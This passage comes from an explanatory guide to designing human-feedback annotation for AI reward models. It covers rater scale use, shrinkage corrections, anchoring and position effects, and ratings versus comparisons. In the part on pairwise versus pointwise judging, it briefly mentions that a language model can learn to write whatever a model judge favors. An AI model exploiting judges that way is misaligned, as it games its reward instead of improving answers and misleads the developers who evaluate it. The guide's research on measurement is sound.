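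This works only if raters score some of the same answers. If one team rates only the old model's answers and another only the new model's, the program cannot separate the models' quality from the teams' leniency. The overlap can be indirect, as when Clara and David both rate some answers, and David and a third rater both rate others. Koren's baseline also has no term for stretch.

### Vignettes and calibration questions

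The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced *anchoring vignettes* in 2004. Respondents rate their own situation, such as their health, and that of a few imaginary people. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so people who rate them differently are using the scale differently. If one person rates herself 4 and a vignette 3, and another rates himself 3 and the same vignette 2, both place themselves just above the vignette.

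The method assumes that people use the scale for the vignettes in the same way as they do for themselves, and that everyone understands each vignette in the same way. The economist Angus Deaton doubted the second assumption. Readers may imagine the missing details differently, or find it hard to picture a life unlike their own.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, extended the idea to *calibration questions*, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Nine of their 18 questions were vignettes and nine were visual, such as how dark a gray circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. A person's offset and stretch then come from fitting a straight line through her answers plotted against the average answers. In a slightly simplified form, their model is

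rating = 60 + offset + stretch × (average rating of the item − 60) + noise

Among 3,358 crowd workers, offsets had a standard deviation of 7.87 points, and 95% of stretches lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Two raters with no offset and stretches of 1.4 and 0.6 would give 95 and 75 to an item that averages 85, but both would give 60 to an item that averages 60. If nearly all of a chatbot's answers are good, differences in stretch will therefore look like differences in offset.

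As a check, the researchers asked people for their height both in ordinary units and on a 0–100 scale. Correcting for scale use brought the two answers closer together. But the researchers estimate that only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of questions, so ratings of gray circles cannot capture everything about how a person rates her happiness.

The reference items described earlier for detecting drift can also serve as calibration questions. They avoid Deaton's objection better than vignettes do, because raters see the chatbot's whole answer and don't have to imagine missing details. But raters can still differ in what they know. A physicist who spots an error and gives an answer 20 points is not stricter than a layperson who misses it and gives 80, so reference items should be ones all raters can judge.

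Even 18 calibration questions give only rough estimates for one person. The standard errors that Benjamin and colleagues report imply that noise made up about a fifth of the variance in the estimated offsets and half in the estimated stretches. Undoing a stretch means dividing by it, so an estimate close to zero can produce an absurd result. The researchers therefore correct averages and other statistics for whole groups, and advise against correcting individual answers.

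### Correcting part of the way

*Shrinkage* offers a compromise for individual raters. It pulls the estimate for one rater toward the average of all raters, more strongly when that rater has given few ratings. The share of the estimate that remains is

weight = variance of offsets / (variance of offsets + noise variance / number of ratings)

Suppose offsets vary between raters with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points) and single ratings carry a noise variance of 400 (20 points). A rater with six ratings averages 15 points above everyone else. The weight is

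100 / (100 + 400/6) = 0.6

so the developer subtracts 0.6 × 15 = 9 points from her scores. The other 6 points are, on the best guess, luck.

| Number of ratings | Weight | Correction for an average 15 points high | Squared error after full correction | Squared error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 400 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 6.4 | 133 | 57 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 67 | 40 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 12.9 | 17 | 14 |
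| 100 | 0.96 | 14.4 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns show the average squared error that remains in the raters' offsets after each kind of correction, where 100 is the error without any correction. With fewer than four ratings per person, subtracting the full difference is worse than making no correction, which may be what happened to the conference reviews. Shrinkage is better than either at every number of ratings, provided the two variances are right.

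The developer can estimate the variances from the data. If each rater's scores vary around her own average with a variance of 400, the raters' averages over six ratings should have a variance of 400/6, or about 67, through chance alone. If the averages actually have a variance of 167, the remaining 100 is the variance of the offsets.

### When a high average is real

The formula treats any lasting difference between raters' averages as a difference in how they use the scale, which is wrong if some raters received better answers. Assigning answers at random solves this problem, because the quality of the answers each rater receives then varies only by chance and counts as noise. Having several raters score the same answers is more efficient, because each answer's agreed score can be subtracted from its ratings. If differences between answers account for half of the noise variance of 400, the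 subtraction leaves 200, and the weight for six ratings rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

Centering can also remove real differences in satisfaction. Suppose a chatbot writes poor Finnish, so Finnish-speaking users rate it 50 on average and English-speaking users rate it 80. Centering gives both groups an average of zero, which hides a fault the developer needs to find. If both groups also rated the same reference items, the developer could tell whether the Finnish speakers rate more strictly or get worse answers.

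Even when raters score shared items, we can't always tell why their scores differ. If two people give the same poem 60 and 80, they may use the scale differently, or one may enjoy the poem more. The distinction matters little for training a single reward model, as long as the difference is the same for every answer, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know how satisfied each group is.

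PRISM, whose participants scored answers from 1 to 100, shows how easily a collection can end up without shared items. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that each rating is linked to an anonymous code for the rater, which any correction needs. But participants chose their own topics. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how each participant wrote an opening prompt, rated answers from up to four models, and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Someone who asked easy questions probably saw better answers, so a high average may come from the rater, her questions or the models she continued with.

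### A test on 1,394 raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied shrinkage to PRISM. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means that the method estimates the variances from the data, as in the calculation above. Raj first trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's preferences together, then fitted a line for each rater:

rater's score = stretch × reward model's score + offset

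The method shrinks each rater's stretch and offset toward the population's values. Raj tested it on ratings that had played no part in fitting the lines:

| Method | Root mean square error, in points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment of the reward model's scores | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

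PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using a single line for everyone. Most of the gain came from giving each rater a separate line, and shrinkage added a little more. PRISM resembles the worked example. Its offset variance is 115.7 and its noise variance is about 552, so a rater with six ratings gets a weight of about 0.56 for her offset.

PEBS did not change how often the reward model picked the answer a rater preferred, which was 68.34% of the time both before and after. The same rater judges both answers in a pair, so her offset cancels, and a positive stretch keeps the two scores in the same order. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative stretch after shrinkage. PEBS estimates how a rater uses the scale but not which answers she likes, so if the reward model ranks two answers wrongly for her, they stay in the wrong order.

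Correction can still matter for training methods that use the size of a score. It reduced the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7% on average, but a minority of raters accounted for the improvement, and for the typical pair it was close to zero. Raj links the improvement to raters with unusual offsets. Offsets cancel in this loss too, so the improvement must come from correcting for how widely raters spread their scores.

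Raj also relabeled PRISM's pairs with the corrected scores and trained language models on the new labels. Accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But the correction doesn't change which response in a rater's pair scores higher, so the uncorrected reward model would presumably have produced almost the same labels. The gain may come from the relabeling rather than the correction.

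Raj ran an *ablation*, a test that removes one component at a time, to see how much each part of PEBS contributes. Correcting only the offset reduced the error on PRISM by 7.46%, and correcting only the stretch reduced it by 0.74%. The offset correction helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. Most of the benefit on PRISM thus comes from learning that some people score high and others low. But on PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, either correction alone made the predictions worse, while the two together reduced the error by 9.66%. The small role of stretch may therefore be peculiar to PRISM.

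PluriHarms also helps show whether the offsets are real. Its 100 annotators gave 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts, exactly enough for each annotator to have rated every prompt. Differences in the prompts can therefore hardly explain the annotators' different averages, although some annotators may sincerely see more harm than others.

On PRISM, the gain shrank to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations instead of single ratings. Part of what looked like a rater's offset was probably due to the conversation, for instance an easy topic. A developer who tests a correction on ratings from the same conversations used to fit it will overestimate its value.

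### Where the correction fails

The largest failures came in a different kind of test, on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five rated qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. In reward models that Raj trained on the coherence scores, the correction cut the error on coherence by 42% when the underlying language model was Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B.

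In both failures the reward model gave nearly the same score to every answer. A line fitted through points that lie almost directly above one another has an unreliable slope, which could explain the failures, though Raj does not claim to have shown the cause. It is therefore worth checking how widely a reward model's scores spread before fitting anything to them. The failures are not evidence against correcting human raters. Three reward models that Raj tested on PRISM and PluriHarms, one of them from the Llama family, all gave improvements.

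Failures with very few ratings are directly relevant to human raters. PEBS did worse than a single line for everyone at around three ratings per person, and better from five onward. In the worked example, shrinkage helps even with one rating, but there the developer knows the variances and estimates only an offset. PEBS has to estimate both an offset and a stretch from three ratings. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to do as well as the single line.

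Shrinkage can also make estimates worse for unusual raters. By Raj's count, it helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. If members of a minority give fewer ratings than others, the method pulls their estimates harder toward the majority's. Grouping raters by demographic traits would not solve this, because gender was the only one of six traits that predicted the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Raj recommends checking the results for minority raters separately.

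### Planning a collection that allows correction

Four decisions before the first rating make correction much easier:

- Keep a stable code for each rater. Without it, nobody can separate raters from answers later.
- Assign answers at random, and let raters overlap.
- Give every rater some reference items that cover the whole scale. In the worked example, with a noise variance of 200 after subtracting the agreed scores, 20 reference items determine an offset to within about 3 points. A stretch needs more.
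- Repeat some reference items every few weeks. Benjamin and colleagues found that about half of the variance in offsets, and nearly 90% of the variance in stretches, persisted over a typical gap of seven weeks. An old estimate of someone's leniency may no longer hold.

### Using scores without knowing the scale

The corrections so far assume that raters distort the scale in a simple, usually linear way. Wang and Shah proved that even without such an assumption, scores contain information beyond each rater's ranking, which many researchers had believed was the only useful part.

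The simplest case has two items and two reviewers, each of whom scores one item, assigned at random. Each reviewer can use the scale in any way, as long as they would always give a better item a higher score. Neither reviewer has judged both items, so there is no ranking to use, and a random guess about which item is better is right 50% of the time.

Choosing the item with the higher score may be no better than guessing when different raters score each item. Ana, a strict rater, would give answers X and Y a 3 and a 2, while Ben, a lenient one, would give them a 5 and a 4. If they each rate only one answer, Ben's score is always higher, so this rule picks whichever answer he happened to receive.

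The size of the gap helps. When Ben receives the better answer, X, the scores are 5 and 2, a gap of 3. When he receives Y, they are 4 and 3, a gap of 1. The gap is larger when the higher score belongs to the better answer, so a large gap deserves more trust. Wang and Shah choose the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

and otherwise choose the other one. With a gap of 3, the rule chooses the higher score, correctly, 87.5% of the time. With a gap of 1, it chooses the higher score, wrongly, 75% of the time and is right in the remaining 25%. On average it is right 56.25% of the time. Wang and Shah prove that the rule beats guessing for every pair of increasing scales, and that no rule without an element of chance can do so.

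The result extends to larger groups. When half of the reviewers score one item and half score the other, neither the mean nor the median is guaranteed to beat guessing, however many reviewers take part. One reviewer with extremely high scores can decide the outcome. A majority vote over pairs of scores, each judged by the chance-based rule, is guaranteed to beat guessing. For a longer list in which each reviewer scores two items, a method that uses the scores finds the exact order more often than any method that uses only the rankings. The proof for longer lists assumes that every order of the items is equally likely beforehand.

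This result applies to AI feedback only if a better answer always gets a strictly higher score, which a five-point scale cannot ensure because raters must give many unequal answers the same number. Scores must also agree with the order the rater would choose. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks for this reason, and note that rankings are often faster and easier to collect there. Even when two reviewers use the scale identically and without noise, so that the higher score is always right, the rule sometimes picks the lower one.

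The two-item result compares scores with rankings when no reviewer has seen both items. If Ana or Ben could compare X with Y, either would choose X every time in this noise-free setting, which is much better than 56%. The theorem matters most for existing data, or for tasks so long that one person can judge only one item.

### What comparisons cancel and what they keep

A comparison removes the offset without any estimate of its size, so it needs no minimum number of ratings per person. Stretch is more complicated. The Bradley–Terry model can include a number for how decisive each rater is:

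P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−decisiveness × (r(A) − r(B))))

When one answer leads another by one point, a rater with a decisiveness of 0.5 prefers the leading answer 62% of the time, compared with 73% for a rater with a decisiveness of 1 and 88% for one with a decisiveness of 2.

Whether a rater with a large stretch also chooses more consistently depends on where the noise arises. Benjamin and colleagues distinguish errors in judging an item from errors in placing the slider. A stretch enlarges errors of judgment and real differences by the same proportion, so a rater who merely likes the ends of the scale will choose no more consistently than others. Errors in placing the slider arise after the stretch, so a larger stretch makes the real differences stand out more and her choices become more consistent. Plain comparisons cannot distinguish a rater who sees large differences from one who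 judges with little noise.

Differences in raters' decisiveness mainly distort the distances between answers. Suppose two pairs both have a true gap of one point. If raters with a decisiveness of 0.5 judge the first pair and raters with a decisiveness of 2 judge the second, a model that ignores decisiveness will estimate gaps of 0.5 and 2. The better answer still scores higher in both pairs, but the reward model learns to treat one improvement as four times as large as the other.

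Assigning pairs to raters at random prevents this from favoring one kind of answer. With enough shared pairs, a developer can also estimate each rater's decisiveness and shrink the estimate toward the average. However, methods designed for ratings may not work for comparisons. Raj's formula for predicting how much PEBS reduces error was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four collections of numerical scores. On MultiPref's graded comparisons, it predicted an 18% reduction, but the actual reduction was 0.5%.

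## Controlling what raters see first: anchoring and order effects

A rater's scores depend partly on how strict she is and partly on what she has just seen. *Anchoring* is the tendency for a judgment to shift toward a number or item seen beforehand. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asking what share of the United Nations' members were African. People who saw a high number gave higher estimates, although they knew the number was random.

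### Re-rating films on MovieLens

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether a displayed score anchors people's opinions. They asked users of the film site MovieLens to rate films they had already rated. Some users saw no prediction. Others saw a number that looked like the site's prediction but was actually their own earlier rating, which the researchers had randomly left unchanged, raised by one point or lowered by one point.

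*Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009), a university lecture on recommender systems, summarizes results from Cosley and colleagues, who had users re-rate films. Users were consistent on about 60% of the films, and more often when they saw an accurate prediction. When the researchers shifted the prediction, the new ratings tended to shift the same way. Users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, but their ratings still followed those predictions.

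When annotators rate the same item twice to check their consistency, they will look more consistent than they are if they see the same suggested score both times.

The users were rating films from memory, perhaps years after watching them. Someone who has half forgotten a film may sensibly treat the displayed number as a reminder. Annotators have just read the answer they are rating, so the effect could be much weaker.

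### Rating something new

In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) removed the role of memory by having people rate something they had just watched or read. Their 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes three experiments in detail, all using a five-star scale with half stars.

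In the first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Most were told, before or after watching, that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 or 4.5 stars, but the number was made up.

| What viewers saw | Mean rating after "4.5" | Mean rating after "1.5" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| Prediction after the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
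| Prediction before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

Viewers who saw no prediction averaged 3.22. Because the predicted rating had a similar effect whether viewers saw it before or after the episode, Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it influences people as they form their answer, not as they experience the show. A developer therefore gains little by waiting until an annotator has finished reading to show her a suggested score, and has to keep it hidden until she has submitted her own.

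The researchers also conclude that people discount a system that seems unreliable, but the experiment supports this only weakly. The gap shrank by 0.45 stars when the system was described as unfinished. That reduction is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. Labeling a suggestion as experimental is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

The second experiment used a real recommender system and 197 new participants. Participants saw the system's actual prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Relative to the system's actual predictions, ratings in the raised group were 0.52 stars higher than in the lowered group. Showing the actual prediction made no difference compared with showing none.

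In the third study, 61 people each rated 40 jokes shown with predicted ratings that the researchers had shifted by −1.5 to +1.5 stars. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for every star of shift, and the relationship was linear. Even small errors in a displayed score therefore change ratings, in proportion to their size. The correlation between shift and rating varied widely across individuals, from −0.27 to 0.87.

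The displayed scores in the first two experiments were three stars apart, so each star of difference shifted ratings by 0.23 and 0.17 stars, respectively. Ratings of jokes may be more susceptible because people have weaker opinions about jokes, or because rating 40 in a row encourages shortcuts. Annotators also rate many items in a row.

### How a displayed score damages the data

A simple model of the effect is

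rating = opinion + pull × (displayed score − opinion)

With a pull of 0.35, an answer that an annotator would have given a 3 gets about 3.5 if the page displays a 4.5.

Suppose the displayed score comes from a reward model, and the developer then uses the ratings to test that same model. If the model's score is wrong by one point, the annotators' ratings move 0.35 points toward it, so the model appears to be wrong by only 0.65 points.

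Training on such ratings also slows the correction of mistakes. If the next reward model learns the anchored ratings perfectly, 0.35 points of the original error remain. If the developer then shows raters the new model's scores and repeats the process, about 0.12 points remain. The error would have disappeared in one round if raters had not seen the scores.

It is tempting to solve the formula for the opinion and correct the ratings afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls this approach "very problematic", probably because anchoring varies so much between users and items. Take an annotator who ignores the display and gives a 3 beside a displayed 4.5. A correction that assumes a pull of 0.35 changes her rating to

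(3 − 0.35 × 4.5) / (1 − 0.35) = 2.19

This introduces an error of 0.81 points, more than the 0.53 points that the correction is meant to remove from a typical rater.

### Displays that pull less

Some systems have to show a score. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), compared seven ways of displaying predicted ratings for jokes. They raised some predictions by one star and lowered others by one star, then measured the gap between the resulting ratings.

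| Display | Gap in ratings, in stars |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Two possible values | 0.45 |

Numbers pulled ratings more than graphics did, while precision made no detectable difference. None of the displays eliminated the effect.

A second experiment varied how people answered as well as what they saw. These are the gaps in stars:

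| | Graphic answer | Numeric answer |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic display | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Numeric display | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The gap was about 30% smaller when the display and the answer had different formats, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Bockstedt calls this *scale compatibility* in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020). He suggests that asking for people's opinions in nonnumerical terms can reduce the bias if they see a percentage first.

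By this reasoning, an annotation form pre-filled with a model's scores is about the worst design available, because the suggestion is already in the box where the annotator's answer goes. A slider whose handle starts at 50 may have a similar effect. The developer can leave the form blank and show the handle only when the annotator clicks.

### Suggested labels, earlier labels and model names

Experiments on annotation with AI assistance show the same pattern. In a 2025 study by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, 410 crowd workers labeled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and followed the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate language models, the models' measured performance rose, as in the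 test described above.

The effort required to disagree also matters. In an experiment that Jacob Beck and colleagues reported in 2025, 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they found, instead of just flagging them, accepted more wrong suggestions. Rating tasks should therefore require as much work to accept a suggestion as to reject it.

Showing raters an earlier rater's label creates a different problem, because it can inflate the agreement between raters that developers use as evidence of quality. Suppose two annotators who work independently agree on 73% of comparisons. If the second one sees the first one's choice and copies it 30% of the time, they will agree on 0.30 + 0.70 × 73% = 81%, so the data will look better even though the second annotator has contributed less.

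Knowing who wrote a text can also affect how people rate it. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found in 2023 that people rated persuasive texts more highly when they knew a human expert had written them, whereas knowing that an AI had written them made little difference. Annotators may similarly favor answers from a company they admire. Hiding the label is not always enough, because chatbots sometimes mention their own names in their answers. The developer should remove these names too.

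When the work is hard, hiding all other assessments from raters can cause them to miss errors. OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that people reviewing code from ChatGPT did better with a model's written criticism than without it about 60% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to collect the rater's judgment first, then show her the criticism and let her revise, saving both judgments. The criticism should point to specific faults she can check and leave out any overall score.

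### The answer rated just before

Previously rated items can act as anchors, just as numbers can. *Netflix Prize* (Slee, 2009) quotes an account of how Gavin Potter, a contestant, used this idea to predict film ratings. Someone who has just given three films four stars will probably give five to a slightly better film. After a run of one-star films, they might give that same film only four or even three. Potter found this kind of inertia in the Netflix data.

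Netflix's customers chose which films to rate and when, so anchoring is not the only explanation for a run of high scores. A customer in a good mood may rate everything generously for an evening, and one who rates several favorites in a row will give them all high scores without any bias.

Studies of professional judges find that the previous case affects their judgments, but not always in the same direction. Lysann Damisch, Thomas Mussweiler and Henning Plessner reported in 2006 that Olympic gymnastics judges moved their scores toward the previous gymnast's score. In 2016, Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported the opposite in American asylum courts, where judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one.

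A developer can't know in advance which way an earlier answer will shift annotators' scores, but randomizing the order makes the direction unimportant, because good and bad answers are then equally likely to follow a strong one. If every annotator reads the old model's answer before the new model's, the old answer will always bias the new model's scores.

Comparisons have an advantage over ratings because both answers in a pair follow the same earlier material. If a weak previous answer makes an annotator more generous to both by the same amount, the effect cancels out, just as a constant offset in the annotator's ratings does.

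### The other answer as an anchor

In a comparison, though, the other answer is also part of the context and can affect the judgment. Christopher Hsee showed this in a 1996 experiment that asked people how much they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
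|---|---|---|
| People who saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that 20,000 is more. People who saw the dictionaries side by side gave more weight to the number of entries, which is hard to judge alone. In this case that probably improved the decision, since the number of entries matters more than the cover.

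Chatbot answers can differ in length, number of sources and amount of formatting, which are easy to compare at a glance but are weak evidence of whether an answer is right. Seeing two answers together may not make a subtle error easier to notice. But if they give different dates for the same event, the conflict alerts the annotator to a mistake she would have missed in either answer alone. Side-by-side viewing therefore helps annotators judge some qualities and makes others harder to judge, and Hritik Bansal and colleagues did find that annotators favored different qualities when rating answers than when comparing the same answers.

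The same thing can happen to ratings. If annotators rate two answers on the same page, each answer's score may depend on the other answer. A developer who wants to know how good an answer is by itself should have annotators rate it on a separate page.

The best evidence on whether ratings or comparisons are more easily swayed by irrelevant features comes from language models acting as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tuhina Tripathi, Manya Wadhwa and colleagues gave weaker answers features that judges tend to favor but that do not improve an answer. The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared two answers, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

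Comparisons may have done worse partly because even a slight bias can decide between two nearly equal answers, though the same sensitivity makes small real improvements easier to detect. The result comes from model judges, and people may not be distracted by the same features. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that comparisons are the safer format when a language model can learn to write whatever the judge likes.

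### Left, right, first and last

Position can decide a comparison even when the options are identical. In a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Of these shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. In a 2009 study by Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues, people who tasted several samples of the same wine, believing them to be different, tended to prefer the first. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the task, so a developer can't infer from these studies which position raters of AI responses will favor.

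Models used as judges can show large position effects. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues asked three models to compare two answers, then to compare them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favored whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent in 24% and favored whichever came first in 75%. These models are long out of date, and the test was hard because the answers were deliberately close in quality. The results are still a reason for developers to check any model judge for position effects, but the test didn't measure the size of the effect in people.

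The Bradley–Terry model can include position as an advantage b for the answer on the left:

P(left over right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(left) − r(right) + b)))

If b is 0.4, the better answer wins as follows:

| Lead of the better answer | Wins on the left | Wins on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 95% |

Position affects raters' choices most when the two answers are close in quality. If a new model's answers always appear on the left, it will win 60% of the time even if it is no better than the old model. Randomizing the sides brings that average back to 50%. When the answers differ in quality, it brings the win rate to within about a percentage point of what it would be with no position effect. Position bias is therefore one of the easiest problems to fix. Randomizing doesn't reduce bias from length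 or formatting, because those features stay with the answer whichever side it appears on.

To measure b, the developer shows some pairs to the same annotator twice, with the sides reversed the second time. An annotator who chooses the left side both times has chosen a different answer each time. In the formula, the quality of the answers cancels from the ratio of such cases to those in which she chose the right side twice, which leaves

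b = ½ × log(left twice / right twice)

Suppose annotators judge 200 pairs in both orders. They choose the same answer both times in 130 pairs, the left side twice in 45 and the right side twice in 25. Then b is ½ × log(45/25) = 0.29, so the left answer would win about 57% of comparisons between equally good answers. Without position bias, the 70 changed choices should split about evenly, and a split of 45 to 25 is unlikely to be chance. The total number of changed choices can't show this bias, because annotators who are guessing also change their choices.

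### Setting up the annotation page

Most of the precautions cost little if the developer takes them before collection starts:

1. **Hide scores, earlier labels and model names** until the annotator has submitted her judgment. If the project depends on suggestions, withhold them from a random tenth of the work. When the suggestion is 5 and annotators average 4.0 without seeing it but 4.4 after seeing it, the pull is 0.4 / 1.0, or 40%.
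2. **Randomize the order of the items and the sides of each pair**, separately for each annotator, and save both. To look for a sequence effect, check whether an annotator's rating depends on how *other* people rated the item she saw just before. Her own previous rating is a poor guide, because a generous annotator gives high scores to both items.
3. **Repeat some pairs with the sides reversed.** Use different pairs from those in the repeat check. An excess of choices for one side indicates a position effect.
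4. **Start with a practice set that spans the quality range.** The psychologist Allen Parducci showed in the 1960s that people fit their ratings to the range of items they have seen. An annotator whose first ten answers are all mediocre may give the best of them a 5, then have no higher score for an excellent one. If reference items get different scores early in a session than late in it, the practice set was too short or too narrow.

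The practice set is a deliberate anchor. Seeing the agreed scores for practice answers teaches annotators what the levels mean, whereas they might just copy a score shown for an answer they are about to judge. Every annotator should see the same practice answers, because a later batch that practices on stronger answers may adopt higher standards, and its ratings would then not be comparable with the earlier batch's. The developer should also keep the practice answers out of the training data.

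## Testing ratings against comparisons on the same material

An ordinary comparison differs from an ordinary rating in two ways. The annotator sees two answers together, and she chooses one instead of scoring each. Researchers can separate the effects of these differences by showing both answers together and asking for a score on each. Most direct tests introduce both differences at once, so when comparisons do better, either one may be the reason.

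### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. They randomly assigned workers either to type a number for each item or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then converted the typed numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

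Five tasks had correct answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and judging how well images matched a search, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. The figures in the table come from the published version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and colleagues, 2016).

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, typing numbers | Time, comparing | Time, typing numbers |
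|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano tones | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons produced fewer errors than ratings in six of the seven tasks. The gap was largest for circles and piano tones, which people can easily tell apart but seldom describe with numbers. Judging taglines and images is more like judging a chatbot's answers, because it asks for an opinion. Comparisons did slightly worse for taglines and slightly better for images, and both gaps are small enough to be chance. In the 2014 version, comparisons produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, with a much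 larger gap for distances (17% against 46%).

The times are medians for a whole task. If each item appeared in only one pair, workers who compared items gave half as many answers as workers who typed numbers. In that case, each comparison took about as long as typing a number, so comparing saved little time per judgment.

### How much less noisy a comparison has to be

A lower error rate doesn't settle which format is better, because a number also shows how far apart two items are. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated how accurately each format recovers the true values of d items from n judgments spread evenly over them. For ratings, the average squared error per item is

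(rating noise)² × d / n

and for comparisons it is

c × (comparison noise)² × d / n

where c depends on how widely the items differ relative to the noise. Comparisons are better if c × (comparison noise)² is less than (rating noise)². The number of items and the number of judgments both drop out, provided there are enough judgments, so a developer can choose the format from a small pilot. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of each format on a few items with known answers.

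The 2014 formulas give only a range for c. If the items' values span twice the comparison noise, c is between 0.00002 and 10,000, which is too wide a range to give the rule a usable threshold.

For two answers of nearly equal quality, the threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose that m people either rate both answers or compare them, so that both formats require the same amount of reading. If the noise follows the normal distribution and its size is known, the squared error in the estimated gap between the answers is

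ratings: 2 × (rating noise)² / m

comparisons: (π/2) × (comparison noise)² / m

Comparisons are better than ratings if their noise is less than 1.13 times the rating noise. If someone compares two answers by silently scoring both and subtracting, the comparison noise is √2, or 1.41, times the rating noise, so ratings are better. Comparing has to be at least 20% less noisy than silent subtraction to make up for the detail it discards.

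The requirement is weaker if different people rate the two answers, because their offsets then add to the rating noise. Using Raj's variance estimates for PRISM, comparing would need to be about 12% less noisy than silent subtraction. A coarse rating scale would weaken the requirement further. From error rates on Mechanical Turk, Shah and colleagues conclude that comparison noise is less than 1.41 times the rating noise. This is evidence that people do more than subtract, but it does not show that the ratio is as low as 1.13.

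In a second, more direct test of the formats, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and used their answers to estimate the items' true values. The order score in the table, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the estimated order matches the true order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, typing numbers | Order score, comparing | Order score, typing numbers |
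|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano tones | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave the better order in all three tasks, but for spelling mistakes the squared errors were practically equal. The large advantage of comparisons for distances may come partly from wild guesses. A worker who types 20,000 miles instead of 2,000 can badly distort an average of five answers, whereas a wrong comparison counts as only one vote. A five-point scale also limits how far one answer can move the average, so the advantage over ordinary ratings would probably be smaller.

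Simulations in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) support the idea that neither format has a large built-in advantage. For the same budget, ratings, comparisons and a mixture of the two recovered the true scores almost equally well, with a slight edge for comparisons.

### Which items to compare

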